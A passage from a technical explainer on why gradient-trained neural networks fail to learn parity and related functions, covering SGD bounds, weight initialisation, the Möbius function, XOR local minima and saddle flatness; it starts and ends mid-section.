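Drawing random weights would not produce such a network. Abbe and Sandon also trained an ordinary one, with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, on images of a 13 × 13 grid with randomly placed black squares. The label was the parity of the number of black squares, which is full parity on 169 bits. The network fitted its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. It had enough data, since Gaussian elimination needs far fewer than 1,000 examples to solve for 169 unknowns.

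Noise can make SGD fail even when it trains on single examples. The construction tolerates a small amount, but Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD fails on hidden-subset parity when both the starting weights and the updates are noisy enough, provided that the loss does not change too sharply with small changes in the weights. SGD also fails if each step may change only a few weights, each stored with limited memory, unless the number of steps is exponential in n.

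### Batch size against precision

Most training uses neither one example per step nor all possible inputs. Abbe and Sandon's bound for batches of b examples compares the real run with a run on junk data, in which every label is a coin flip. A network trained on coin flips has 50% accuracy. If the noise in the updates hides the difference between the two runs, the real network cannot do much better. For hidden-subset parity, the bound on accuracy is

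1/2 + (J/σ) × (1/b + 1/2ⁿ)^(1/4),

approximately, where σ is the size of the noise and J is the total length of the gradient steps in the junk run. With a huge batch, the bracket is close to zero and so is the network's advantage over guessing. With b = 1, the bracket is about 1 and the bound rules out nothing.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues worked out how the answer depends on rounding. In their model, the computer clips each component of each example's gradient to between −1 and 1, averages the gradients over the batch and rounds the result to a multiple of ρ.

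Changing one example in a batch of b can change the average gradient by about 1/b. If the rounding precision ρ is smaller than that, the effect of a single example survives the rounding, and a suitably built network can recover the example from it. This provably works whenever b is less than 1/(8ρ), and SGD can then simulate any algorithm that learns from examples.

The average gradient over a batch of b examples is within about 1/√b of the population average. When b is well above log(n)/ρ², this gap is well below ρ. The rounded gradient then contains nothing that a statistical query would not give, so SGD is no more powerful than an SQ algorithm. How powerful SGD is between the two limits is an open question.

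For n = 100, the limits are roughly as follows:

| precision ρ | SGD can imitate any learner for batches below | SGD is no stronger than SQ for batches well above |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁷ | 16 | 75,000 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 128 | 5 million |
| 2⁻²⁴ | 2 million | 10¹⁵ |

Gradient descent that reuses the same m training examples at every step follows the same rule, and can simulate any learner that uses m examples if ρ is below 1/(8m). With exact arithmetic, the batch can be any size.

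If single precision corresponds to a ρ of about 2⁻²⁴, ordinary training with a batch of 32 falls well inside the range where a cleverly built network could learn parity. Any explanation of why ordinary networks fail there must therefore use something specific about the network, such as its architecture or starting weights, rather than rely only on a theorem about gradients in general.

### One fixed parity

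The bound G²/N comes from averaging over N possible targets. Full parity is a single target, so the bound becomes G², which is too weak to rule out learning. Yet Nye and Saxe's deep networks failed on full parity, and so did the network trained on images of black squares.

Symmetry lets us extend an argument about a class of parities to some individual parities. If a network's initial input weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, relabelling the input bits doesn't change how well it trains on average. A network that can learn the parity of the first 25 bits out of 50 can therefore learn the parity of any 25 equally well, so we can treat that single target as a class of about 10¹⁴. But there are only 50 subsets of 49 bits and only one of all 50, so relabelling doesn't help with full parity and helps very little with parities that leave out just a few bits. *On the non-universality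 of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) extends the relabelling argument to other symmetries.

Shoshani and Shamir's theorem on ReLU networks with one hidden layer applies to each fixed parity separately. The network starts from Gaussian weights, and training uses the exact population gradient with Gaussian noise added at every step. The loss is the negative of the average product of the output and the correct sign, so it is 0 for a network that always outputs 0 and −1 for one that computes the parity exactly. A network with k + 1 hidden units can reach −1.

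The theorem shows that after T steps the loss is still within e^(−k/18) of zero, except with a probability that is roughly T × e^(−k/18) for ordinary step sizes and noise levels. Real progress therefore takes a number of steps exponential in k. The theorem requires n to be at least 30 and k to be at least 72 times the logarithm of a quantity that grows with n, T, the network's width and the noise. With noise of standard deviation 1, 1,000 steps and the minimum number of hidden units, full parity meets this condition only at about 1,700 bits or more. The theorem explains why the difficulty grows so fast, but its constants are too loose to account for failures at 16 or 30 bits.

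A hidden ReLU unit is active when the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, w·x + b, is positive. The gradient for its weights depends on how strongly this on/off pattern correlates with the parity. The proof relies on these correlations, which are called Fourier coefficients.

When a unit's weights are all equal, its correlation with the full parity shrinks slowly with the number of inputs n, roughly as 1/√n. For example, if 101 inputs all have weight 1, the unit is active when more than half of them are +1, and the size of the correlation is about 0.04. Shoshani and Shamir show that the correlation is typically much smaller with Gaussian weights. With b = 0, its mean square for the parity of k bits is less than 6e^(−k/4), so for 101 bits the typical correlation is below 0.00001.

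The proof expresses the squared correlation as an average over pairs of random inputs x and y. This average depends on the probability that a unit with random weights is active on both inputs in a pair. That probability depends only on the angle between x and y, so it can be expanded in powers of x·y, the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ. Powers lower than k cannot include all k bits of the parity in a single term, so they average to zero. Only powers of k or higher remain, and their total is exponentially small.

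The gradient is much larger where the weights are nearly equal, and a run that reached such a region could make progress. But where the gradient is negligible, the added noise moves the weights in a random walk, and a random walk in so many dimensions almost never finds these regions.

The argument requires that the weights have no preferred direction, so it applies only to this loss and this kind of noise. With squared error, Shoshani and Shamir could prove the result only for a single ReLU unit. They don't prove that ordinary SGD fails, but they conjecture that it does for a very broad class of networks. The theorem also doesn't cover Nye and Saxe's deep sigmoid networks, which were trained with Adam.

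### Starting weights of +1 and −1

If equal weights are so much better, it should help to start near them. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved that it does. They set every hidden weight to +1 or −1 by a coin flip. In the simplest version, all output weights start at zero, only the output weights change, and training uses the same loss as Shoshani and Shamir. A single step of full gradient descent is then enough to learn full parity:

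1. Take one hidden unit and flip the sign of every input whose weight is −1. The unit now gives every input a weight of +1, so it responds only to the number of 1s.
2. These flips change the full parity only by an overall sign s, which is the product of the unit's weights. The unit's correlation with parity is therefore sΔ, where Δ is the correlation for a unit whose weights are all +1. For suitable biases, the size of Δ is about 1/√n.
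3. The gradient step makes the unit's output weight proportional to sΔ.
4. On any input, the unit then contributes Δ² times the correct sign, on average over the coin flips. With enough units, the random variation averages out and the sign of the total is the parity.

About n⁴ hidden units are enough with ReLUs, and about n² with ReLUs capped at 5. For 50 bits, that means 6.25 million and 2,500 units, before constant factors. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−n) over the coin flips, the trained network is right on every input, which meets the strictest of the three standards of success. The method also learns parities that leave out a fixed number of bits, but needs more hidden units to do so. SGD with any batch size also works, in polynomially many steps.

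The same kind of network fails when its starting weights are Gaussian. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues prove that noisy gradient descent from these weights stays exponentially close to 50% accuracy on any parity of at least half the bits, unless the number of steps or hidden units is exponential in n.

They also studied intermediate cases by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the ±1 weights. Full parity remains learnable when σ is at most a constant divided by n, and training fails when σ is above some fixed value, which they do not calculate. Where learning breaks down between these two bounds is still unknown. With pure ±1 weights and no bias, a unit's weighted sum takes only n + 1 values, and each value corresponds to a single parity. Noise spreads these values out until inputs of both parities fall in the same range.

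For a single fixed target, gradient alignment replaces the variance over targets. It is the squared difference between the gradient on the true labels and the gradient on coin-flip labels, averaged over the random starting weights. If it is exponentially small at the start and stays so under added noise, training on the true labels follows the same course as training on coin-flip labels, and the network learns nothing.

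The experiments go beyond the theorems. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers (512, 512 and 64 ReLU units) on the full parity of 50 bits, using SGD, the hinge loss and batches of 64. Test accuracy fell as σ rose. There was some learning at σ = 0.1 and 0.2, but at those same noise levels larger inputs defeated the network. Other changes to the starting weights also stopped it from learning:

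- setting half, a third or a fifth of the ±1 weights to zero
- drawing the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2

Success seems to depend on all the weights having nearly the same size. This works for full parity because the network only has to count all the bits. It would not help with parity over a hidden subset of about half the bits, because the network would also have to learn which bits to count.

### Modular sums and the Möbius function

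Other functions also look like noise under every simple test. The 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues includes a theorem of Shamir's about targets that apply a periodic function, such as a cosine, to a weighted sum of the inputs. If the inputs come from a smooth distribution, such as a Gaussian, and the hidden weights are large enough overall, the gradient barely depends on what those weights are.

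Abbe and Sandon give an example from arithmetic in which a network receives a list of numbers and one digit of their supposed total, and has to decide whether that digit is right. The symbols for the digits are scrambled in an unknown way. A person could work out what the symbols mean by solving linear equations in modular arithmetic. But the different possible scramblings give functions with little correlation, so Abbe and Sandon expect gradient descent to have as much trouble with this task as with parity. They contrast this with photographs, where even a crude feature is somewhat useful. For example, a blue pixel in the top corner makes it more likely that the picture was taken outdoors, which makes some objects more likely than others.

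Abbe and Boix-Adserà proved that a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights cannot learn sums modulo 8 in polynomial time with SGD, assuming, as cryptographers do, that learning parity from noisy labels is hard. The inputs are n values of +1 or −1, and the label is the remainder when their sum is divided by 8, plus Gaussian noise. Unlike most of the results above, this one covers SGD on single examples.

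The proof uses symmetry again. With Gaussian weights, training works equally well if someone secretly flips the signs of some inputs throughout the data. A network that could learn the original sum could therefore learn the sum with unknown flips. To see the connection with parity, let bᵢ = 1 if input i is −1, and let cᵢ = 1 if its sign has been flipped, with 0 otherwise in both cases. Input i then contributes

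1 − 2bᵢ − 2cᵢ + 4bᵢcᵢ

to the sum. The bᵢ are known, and the cᵢ without a bᵢ beside them add up to one fixed number, which has only four possible effects modulo 8. The last term adds up to 4 times the number of −1s among the flipped inputs. Modulo 8, this is 0 if that number is even and 4 if it is odd, so the label contains the parity of a hidden subset.

The Möbius function μ, from number theory, is a more surprising case. It is 0 for any whole number divisible by a square larger than 1. For other numbers, it is +1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. For example, μ(6) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. It is a kind of parity, but it counts prime factors, which are not visible in the digits.

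Pozdnyakov (*On (not) learning the Möbius function*, 2026) proved that fully connected networks of any depth and width that start from Gaussian weights cannot learn the Möbius function by noisy gradient descent. The network receives either the n digits of a number in a prime base or the number's remainders after division by n different primes. The result holds when the number of steps, the limit on the gradient's size and the inverse of the noise level are all at most polynomial in n. The chance that the trained network does noticeably better than always answering 0 is then smaller than any inverse power of n.

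For binary digits, the proof combines the sign-flip symmetry with the fact that μ has almost no correlation with the parity of any subset of the digits. Ben Green and Jean Bourgain had already shown this low correlation for base 2, and Pozdnyakov extended it to other prime bases. The same proof would not work for full parity, which is itself one of these parities and so correlates perfectly with one of them. Flipping the signs of its inputs gives either the same function or its negative, so it doesn't produce a large class of targets.

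The theorem does not rule out learning where μ is 0. Pozdnyakov cites experiments by David Lowry-Duda in which transformers learned to tell, better than chance, which numbers have a square factor, but struggled to predict μ itself better than chance. The theorem also does not cover a different encoding of the numbers, a network without the symmetry, or another training method. A transformer with learned input representations, trained by SGD, differs in all three ways, but Pozdnyakov expects it to fail too.

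Burstein, Iosevich and Sant (2026), in *Arithmetic functions and learning theory*, found a different kind of hardness, which hidden-subset parity does not have. They place μ, restricted to square-free numbers up to R, in a large class of functions. Any method that can learn every function in this class, whatever the distribution of examples, needs a number of examples proportional to R. With fewer examples, the method lacks information that no amount of computing can supply. This result is about learning the whole class, and does not show that μ by itself requires that many examples.

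## Is training trapped in local minima or slowed by flat regions?

When a network stops improving on parity, its weights may be in a local minimum or in a region where the loss is almost flat. Further training won't help in a local minimum, because gradient descent with small steps never leaves one, but a long enough run should escape a flat region, where a path to lower loss still exists.

The second prediction has exceptions. The curve y = x³ has zero slope at x = 0 but is lower to the left. Gradient descent starting at x = 1 slows down as it approaches 0 and never gets past it, though a little noise would push it past. The loss can also keep approaching a poor value forever while the weights grow without limit. A stopped run is therefore weak evidence of a local minimum by itself, and one has to examine the loss surface around the weights. XOR networks have so few weights that several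 researchers have done this in detail.

### The XOR minimum of 1986

Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, using two designs. One had a single hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output, which makes seven weights and biases. The other had two hidden units and no direct connections, which makes nine. Only two runs failed. Both used two hidden units, and both ended in the same state:

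| input | correct answer | network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | correct |
| 01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | correct |
| 11 | 0 | 0.5 |

In this state, both hidden units switch on whenever the second bit is 1. The output unit receives the same signals for 01 and 11, so it gives both the same output. Because their labels are opposite, the output with the smallest squared error is 0.5. The network reached this state after 6,587 passes through the four patterns at a learning rate of 0.25. More training made the weights larger but didn't improve the outputs. The network escaped this state when the learning rate was 0.5 or more.

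Lisboa and Perantonis (1991) later listed local minima for the same nine-weight network. At each one, the network gives several patterns the same output, the average of their correct answers. The 1986 state is the first row of the table below with the two input bits swapped. Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, tested their five examples by looking for a path from each to a solution along which the error never rises. The last column shows how many of the 16 separate solution regions he reached. The errors are calculated with targets of exactly 0 and 1.

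| patterns with the same output | that output | total squared error | solution regions reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 2 from one example, 1 from another |
| 01, 10, 11 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 00, 01, 11 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 5 |
| all four | 1/2 | 1 | 16 |

Bland first ran backpropagation from the first four examples. Each run stayed close to its starting point, in some cases even after 100,000 iterations, so its training curve would have looked like that of a network stuck in a local minimum.

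Bland then tried a more systematic set of starting points. A threshold unit with two inputs can compute 14 different functions, so three units can be combined in 14³ = 2,744 ways, and he chose one set of weights for each. Sixteen were already solutions. Backpropagation solved XOR from 408 of the others and stopped before reaching a solution from the remaining 2,320. His search program found a path to a solution from every one of those stopping points. The program changes the weights in small steps, rejects any step that raises the error, and works around obstacles. This is strong numerical evidence but not a proof, since a path made of separate steps could jump over a thin ridge of higher error.

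Backpropagation misses these paths because it follows the steepest slope. When the hidden units are saturated, with outputs very close to 0 or 1, the steepest way to reduce the error is often to make all the weights larger. This reduces the error by less and less, and the error approaches a value such as 0.5. The path to a solution starts in a different direction, is almost level at first, and usually curves. Bland concluded that no choice of learning rate or momentum would help in the flat outer regions. Training there never finishes, just as it wouldn't in a local minimum, even though a downhill path exists.

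Bland cites Hirose, Yamashita and Huiya (1991), who found that training always failed when the initial weights were within ±0.05 of zero and mistakenly blamed a local minimum there. Bland could not reproduce such a strong effect. The point where all weights are zero has descending paths to all 16 solution regions, and he found a descending path to a solution from each of about 20,000 other settings near it.

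### What counts as a minimum

In *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers studied a network with one hidden unit and direct connections, using targets of 0.1 and 0.9, which a sigmoid can reach with finite weights. They proved that every stationary point with non-zero error is a saddle point. Some of these saddles are hard to recognise. At one, graphs of the error against each weight separately all suggest a local minimum, but changing several weights together lowers the error.

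In another experiment, training started exactly at the saddle where all weights are zero. There the network outputs 0.5 for every pattern, and the gradients from the four patterns cancel out, so training on the average gradient made no progress. Updating the weights after each pattern moved the network off the saddle, and it reached almost zero error even at a learning rate of 0.01.

Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers also argue that training will reach a solution with probability one, because the saddle points take up no volume in weight space. That inference does not always hold. The flat point on y = x³ also takes up no volume, but gradient descent converges to it from any starting point a short distance to its right.

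For two hidden units without direct connections, the answer depends on how "local minimum" is defined. *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network* (1999) calls a point a local minimum if no nearby point is lower, so every point inside a flat region counts. The paper proves that this network has regions of such minima, in which at least one hidden unit is saturated for two or more patterns. The points on the edges of these regions are saddle points.

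They also prove that from every finite setting of the weights, there is a path to zero error along which the error strictly decreases. Such a path cannot begin at a local minimum, so the minima must lie at infinite weights, where a sigmoid is completely flat. On a computer, rounding can make a nearly flat region completely flat at finite weights. This fits their remark that fewer "local minima" appear in experiments with higher numerical precision.

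Bland uses a stricter definition, in which a local minimum must be lower than every point on the edge of some box around it, and the box may extend to infinity. This excludes a flat region with a way down at its edge, so he could report that the same network has no local minima except its solutions. *XOR has no local minima* (Hamey, 1998) proved that there are none by looking for routes along which a training algorithm could escape from a supposed minimum.

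Adding a third hidden unit does not solve the problem. *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network* (1999), also by Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, describes a region of local minima with non-zero error in a network with three hidden units. Researchers had believed that a network with one fewer hidden unit than training patterns could not have such minima, but the proof they relied on works only with an unusual definition of a local minimum.

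### True traps in other problems

Other problems do have bad local minima at finite weights, even with a single sigmoid unit. In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved that the squared error of a unit with n inputs on m training examples can have ⌊m/n⌋ⁿ separate local minima, where the brackets mean rounding down. Ten examples with two inputs can produce 25 minima, and a hundred examples with ten inputs can produce ten billion.

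Local minima can arise because squared error levels off once a sigmoid saturates. For example, consider a sigmoid neuron with a single weight w and two training examples. The input 10 has a target of 0.55, and the input 0.7 has a target of 0.25.

- Near w = 0 the unit fits the first example well, and the total error is about 0.06.
- At w = −0.5 the first example has almost reached its maximum error, and the total is about 0.32.
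- At w = −1.57 the unit fits the second example exactly. The first example's error has hardly changed, so the total falls back to about 0.30.

Gradient descent from w = −1 therefore ends in the wrong dip. In general, examples on very different scales can each add a dip to the total error where the other examples' errors are flat. With more inputs, Auer and colleagues give each input its own group of examples, so every combination of dips, one per input, is a separate minimum.

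A single sigmoid unit trained on squared error has bad local minima only when no weights fit all the examples. Logarithmic loss, which penalises confident wrong answers much more heavily, removes these minima in every case. If the output is 0.99 and the target is 0, the slope of the squared error with respect to the unit's weighted sum is only about 0.02, compared with 0.99 for logarithmic loss. Switching to logarithmic loss would not free the 1986 XOR network, because its saturated units are in the hidden layer.

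In networks with several units, the existence of an exact fit does not rule out local minima that trap training. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trained one network to imitate another. Both networks summed the outputs of their ReLU units. The inputs were Gaussian, and training used the exact population squared loss. A perfect solution always existed, since the trained network could copy the other one.

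Safran and Shamir proved that bad local minima exist when both networks have the same number of units, for every size from 6 to 20. They ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero, then used exact arithmetic to check that the loss was clearly above zero and that the loss surface curved upwards in every direction. These checks, together with a limit on how fast the curvature could change, guarantee a local minimum within two millionths of the final weights.

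They made 1,000 runs at each size. The table shows how often gradient descent ended in a bad minimum:

| units in the target network | trained network the same size | trained network with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

They trained networks of up to 20 units and found no bad minima in those with two or more extra units.

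The minima Safran and Shamir found are true local minima, and gradient descent often gets stuck in them. But their targets were smooth sums of ReLUs, not parities, and adding a few spare units was enough to avoid the minima. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used several times as many units as the solution needs for 30-bit parity, and training still failed. If local minima caused that failure, they must be harder to remove than the ones Safran and Shamir found.

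### Tree tensor networks

A model can be hard to train on parity even if its loss landscape has no bad minima of the relevant kind. Furman and colleagues show this for tree tensor networks in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. A tree tensor network is a tree of small tables of numbers that are adjusted during training. Each node receives a list of numbers from each branch below it, combines these lists using its table, and passes a new list upwards. The length of the lists passed between nodes is called the bond dimension.

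For parity, lists of length two are enough. The bit 0 becomes (1, 0) and the bit 1 becomes (0, 1). If a node receives the lists u and v, entry c of its output is

the sum over a and b of W(a, b, c) × u(a) × v(b),

where a, b and c are each 0 or 1. The node's table W thus has eight numbers. To compute XOR, set W(a, b, c) to 1 when c is the XOR of a and b, and to 0 otherwise. If both inputs are the bit 1, only the terms with a = b = 1 survive. W(1, 1, 0) is 1 and W(1, 1, 1) is 0, so the output is (1, 0), which stands for 0.

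A balanced tree of these nodes computes the parity of all n bits, like the tree of XORs that Nye and Saxe built from sigmoid units. The tree needs n − 1 nodes, so 32 bits require 31 nodes and 248 numbers. Because the nodes multiply their inputs, the network can compute functions that a linear network cannot.

Different settings of the tables can produce the same function. For example, doubling every number in one node and halving every number in the node above leaves the output unchanged. Furman and colleagues call a setting minimum-norm if no setting that produces the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. Their main theorem is that every local minimum that is also minimum-norm is a global minimum, with zero loss. They checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

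The minimum-norm condition is less restrictive than it may seem. If training starts at a minimum-norm setting and takes infinitely small steps, it stays at minimum-norm settings throughout. A penalty on large weights also pulls training towards them. Without the condition, Furman and colleagues prove the weaker result that every imperfect setting has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. The loss may stay constant at the start of the path, as on the shelves of the XOR surface.

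The theorem holds for every target that the network can represent exactly, including every parity. But the statistical-query argument also applies to these networks, so something other than bad local minima must make parity hard to learn.

### How flat the saddle is

Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddle points slow training. They prove that at least one table is rank-deficient at any stationary point that isn't a global minimum. A rank-deficient table does not make full use of the lists passing through it, so a smaller network could produce the same function.

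In their example for full parity, every number in every table is 1/2. Each node outputs (1/2, 1/2) whatever it receives, so the network gives both answers equal weight on every input and does no better than guessing. They describe this as "halfway" learned, which overstates it. The loss is 0.125, the same as on the first plateau of the four-bit sigmoid network in *N-bit parity*.

Furman and colleagues prove that this point is a saddle of order at least n/2. If θ₀ is the half-learned setting and θ is any setting close enough to it, then

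loss(θ) − loss(θ₀) ≥ −C × (distance from θ₀ to θ)^(n/2 + 1),

where C is a positive constant that they do not calculate.

The exponent comes from the structure of the tree. The loss can fall only if the output becomes correlated with the parity of all n bits. A bottom node whose entries are all 1/2 ignores its two bits, so all n/2 bottom nodes must change. The top node must change too, because otherwise it gives both answers equal weight. The part of the output correlated with parity is therefore a sum of products, each containing at least n/2 + 1 small changes.

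For n = 32, a move of size 0.1 can lower the loss by at most C × 0.1¹⁷. If C were 1, that would be 10⁻¹⁷, about the smallest decrease from 0.125 that double precision can represent.

To get a sense of the waiting time, take the one-dimensional surface −y^(n/2 + 1), which falls away as fast as the bound allows with C = 1. The last column shows how many steps gradient descent needs to get from y = 0.1 to y = 1 at a learning rate of 0.1:

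| n | exponent | largest drop for a move of 0.1 | steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | C × 10⁻⁵ | about 670 |
| 16 | 9 | C × 10⁻⁹ | about 1.6 million |
| 32 | 17 | C × 10⁻¹⁷ | about 4 × 10¹³ |

From y = 0.5, the last case takes only about 1,300 steps, so a saddle like this is a serious obstacle only to a run that comes close to it. The bound holds only within some unspecified distance of one point, and it does not show that training from a typical start passes nearby. General guarantees that gradient methods escape saddle points in polynomial time don't apply here, because they require a direction in which the surface curves downwards, and this saddle has none.

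The theorem about minima relies on several assumptions:

- The loss is the squared error, averaged over all inputs.
- The network can represent the target exactly.
- The network is a tree, so each input enters at only one place.
- The local minimum is minimum-norm.

Furman and colleagues show that bad local minima can appear if these conditions are relaxed freely. In an ordinary network, every input usually feeds every hidden unit, so the network is not a tree, and its units apply sigmoids or ReLUs instead of multiplying their inputs. Safran and Shamir studied ReLU networks with squared error, the population loss and an exact solution, and still found bad local minima. Those three conditions are therefore not enough to extend the theorem to ReLU networks.

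### Which explanation fits parity

Some parity runs clearly crossed flat regions, including Paren's transformer with 80,000 examples and the four-bit network in *N-bit parity*. With small steps and no noise, a local minimum would have trapped them permanently.

For hidden-subset parity with 30 or more bits, flatness is the better explanation. The gradient is nearly the same for almost every target, so a run can stall whether or not local minima are nearby. For full parity, the tree tensor networks show that extreme flatness can occur without bad minima, and Shoshani and Shamir's theorem shows that a ReLU network can spend an exponentially long time where the gradient is negligible. Neither result rules out that ordinary networks also have bad local minima that trap training.

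Local minima are a more plausible cause of failure in small networks with barely enough units. The re-run of the 1986 experiments used the minimum number of units for its design, and some of its failed runs may have been in true local minima. Others may have saturated, as in XOR, or needed more time. Safran and Shamir's test could distinguish these cases by measuring the gradient where the run stopped, then checking whether the surface curves upwards in every direction.

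## How can training end with almost every input right and a few wrong?

Gradient descent lowers the average loss over many inputs, so it can stop or become extremely slow while the network still misclassifies a few of them. This does not always mean that the weights are in a local minimum. A misclassified input may be missing from the training data, or it may contribute so little to the average that other inputs cancel its effect.

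### Errors that cancel

Let f(x) be the network's output on input x, y(x) the correct label, and p(x) the share of the data that x makes up. The squared loss is half the sum of p(x)(f(x) − y(x))² over all inputs. At a stationary point, its derivative with respect to every weight θ is zero:

Σₓ p(x) · (f(x) − y(x)) · ∂f(x)/∂θ = 0.

Each input contributes to the gradient a product of three numbers: how common the input is, how far the output is from the label (the residual), and how much the output changes when θ changes (the sensitivity). The gradient is zero whenever these products sum to zero, so individual residuals can still be large.

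For example, suppose that all inputs are equally common and equally sensitive to θ, and that the network outputs 0.9 on an input whose label is 0. Ninety other inputs with label 1 and output 0.99 cancel that input's contribution to the gradient for θ, because 0.9 − 90 × 0.01 = 0. With a cut-off at 0.5, the network classifies those ninety inputs correctly and the first one incorrectly.

A misclassified input can also stay wrong because its sensitivity is zero. A small change in a ReLU unit's weights has no effect on inputs for which the unit is off. If every hidden unit is off for an input, only the constant term at the output can still change the answer for that input.

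The same residuals must satisfy the condition for every weight at once. In a network with 1,000 weights, 1,000 such sums must all be zero, so extra weights usually leave fewer ways for errors to cancel.

### A counting network with one unit missing

A constructed example shows how few inputs a defect can affect. In the counting network for n = 10, hidden unit hⱼ fires when at least j bits are 1, and the output unit checks whether h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − … − h₁₀ is above 1/2. The defect is one missing hidden unit, with everything else unchanged.

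Without h₅, the total is too low by 1 whenever five or more bits are 1. It is 0 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, so the network outputs 0 for all these inputs. That output is wrong for the 252 + 120 + 10 = 382 inputs with 5, 7 or 9 ones. Without h₁₀, the total changes only when all ten bits are 1.

| deleted unit | numbers of 1s that the network gets wrong | wrong inputs out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 512 |
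| h₃ | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 502 |
| h₅ | 5, 7, 9 | 382 |
| h₇ | 7, 9 | 130 |
| h₉ | 9 | 10 |
| h₁₀ | 10 | 1 |

For n-bit inputs, the all-ones input has a weight of 1/2ⁿ in the population loss, which is about 0.1% for ten bits and less than one in a million for twenty. A sample of 100,000 random 20-bit inputs misses it with probability (1 − 2⁻²⁰)^100,000, or about 0.91. It would take about 3.1 million random inputs to have a 95% chance of including it.

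### Training the damaged network

The network without h₁₀ is wrong on one input, but it is not in a local minimum. To give the loss a slope, we drop the final threshold and use the total itself as the output. We train only the output weights, starting from the values above.

All nine remaining hidden units fire on the all-ones input and on the ten inputs with nine 1s, so the network gives the same output v for all eleven. The correct answer is 1 for the inputs with nine 1s and 0 for the all-ones input, so their total squared error is 10(1 − v)² + v². This error is smallest at v = 10/11, or about 0.91, so training lowers v from 1 to that value.

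The gradient is then zero for every output weight. Each of the ten inputs with nine 1s has a residual of −1/11, and the all-ones input has a residual of 10/11, so these residuals add up to zero. The network still gets the all-ones input wrong. Logarithmic loss leads to the same compromise.

The ten inputs that outweigh the all-ones input are those that differ from it in one bit. Thornton attributed his networks' errors on the missing four-bit pattern to the same kind of neighbours.

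Hidden weights can change too, and nine smooth hidden units are more than enough for ten bits. According to *Minimal Perceptrons for Memorizing Complex Patterns* (2015), parity needs only n/2 + 1 hidden units when n is even, which is six for n = 10. Here is one way to do it with sigmoids:

- Five steep units switch on in turn as the number of 1s, t, passes 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5.
- A sixth unit has such a gentle slope that it is almost a straight line from t = 0 to t = 10. Scale it so that it subtracts t/2.
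- The total is about 0 when t is even and about 1/2 when t is odd.

The minimum of n hidden units that Rumelhart and colleagues gave therefore does not hold for sigmoid units. In *Minimal Feedforward Parity Networks Using Threshold Gates*, Fung and Li (2001) proved this minimum for hard threshold units when n is at most 4.

So the nine-unit network has weights that classify every input correctly, but the example doesn't show whether a downhill path leads to them. If h₁₀ is still present and only its output weight is zero, gradient descent can restore it. The gradient for that weight is the residual on the all-ones input divided by 1,024. At a learning rate of 0.5, if no other weight moves, the answer for that input becomes correct after about 1,420 steps. With 20 bits, the same repair takes about 1.45 million steps, and a researcher who stopped earlier might think the error was permanent.

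### Never sampled, outweighed or trapped

Rare errors can survive training by three different routes, and only one of them is a true local minimum.

**The input may never have been sampled.** Its p(x) in the training loss is then zero, so the network can fit every training example perfectly, reach the lowest possible loss, and still get that input wrong. The weights aren't stuck, and adding the input to the training data would usually give the loss a slope again.

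An input can be **outweighed** by others. It is in the training data, but the weights with the lowest loss, or the lowest that training can reach by going downhill, still get it wrong. For example, with the hidden units fixed, the all-ones input shares one output with ten other inputs, and an output of 10/11 minimises the squared loss over all eleven. Better optimisation of the output weights would therefore not help. Giving the all-ones input more weight would not help by itself either, because the network would get the other ten wrong instead.

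With SGD, the same competition happens over time. If n = 20 and each batch has 32 random inputs, the all-ones input appears about once in 32,768 batches. The twenty inputs one bit away from it appear twenty times as often in total, so later updates soon undo one that helps the all-ones input at their expense.

**Trapped.** The weights are in a true local minimum. To correct the wrong input, training would first have to make other inputs worse.

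Repeated examples can outweigh single ones even in a network with one unit. *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima* (Sontag and Sussmann, 1989) studies a unit with five weights and no bias. It outputs the tanh of its weighted sum, so its output lies between −1 and 1. The training set contains five inputs 15 times each and their negatives once each, all with a target of 1. The unit always gives opposite outputs for an input and its negative, so it can't get both right.

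For one pair, the squared error is 15(1 − s)² + (1 + s)², where s is the output on the repeated input. The error is smallest at s = 7/8, where the unit classifies the 15 copies correctly and the single opposite input incorrectly. Each copy misses its target by 1/8 and the opposite input misses by 15/8, so their contributions to the gradient cancel.

For these ten inputs alone, that setting is the global minimum. Sontag and Sussmann then added 45 copies of an eleventh input, bringing the total to 125 examples. They proved that a local minimum remains close to the old setting, even though setting all the weights to zero now gives a lower error. Training can get stuck at this new minimum, but the unit is wrong on all 45 added copies there, so its errors are not rare.

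The other examples can outweigh a few misclassified ones even when some setting of the weights would get every example right. Sontag and Sussmann cite a proof by Brady, Raghavan and Slawny that backpropagation can leave examples misclassified even though a single unit could classify them all correctly. A loss that doesn't penalise outputs for overshooting their targets avoids this problem.

### Small datasets that trap a network

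Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest datasets that could trap a network. The simplest of their examples has five points and one ReLU unit, followed by an output weight and a constant. The trapped network computes ReLU(x − 3), and a better one computes ReLU(−7x − 4):

| input | target | trapped network | better network |
|---|---|---|---|
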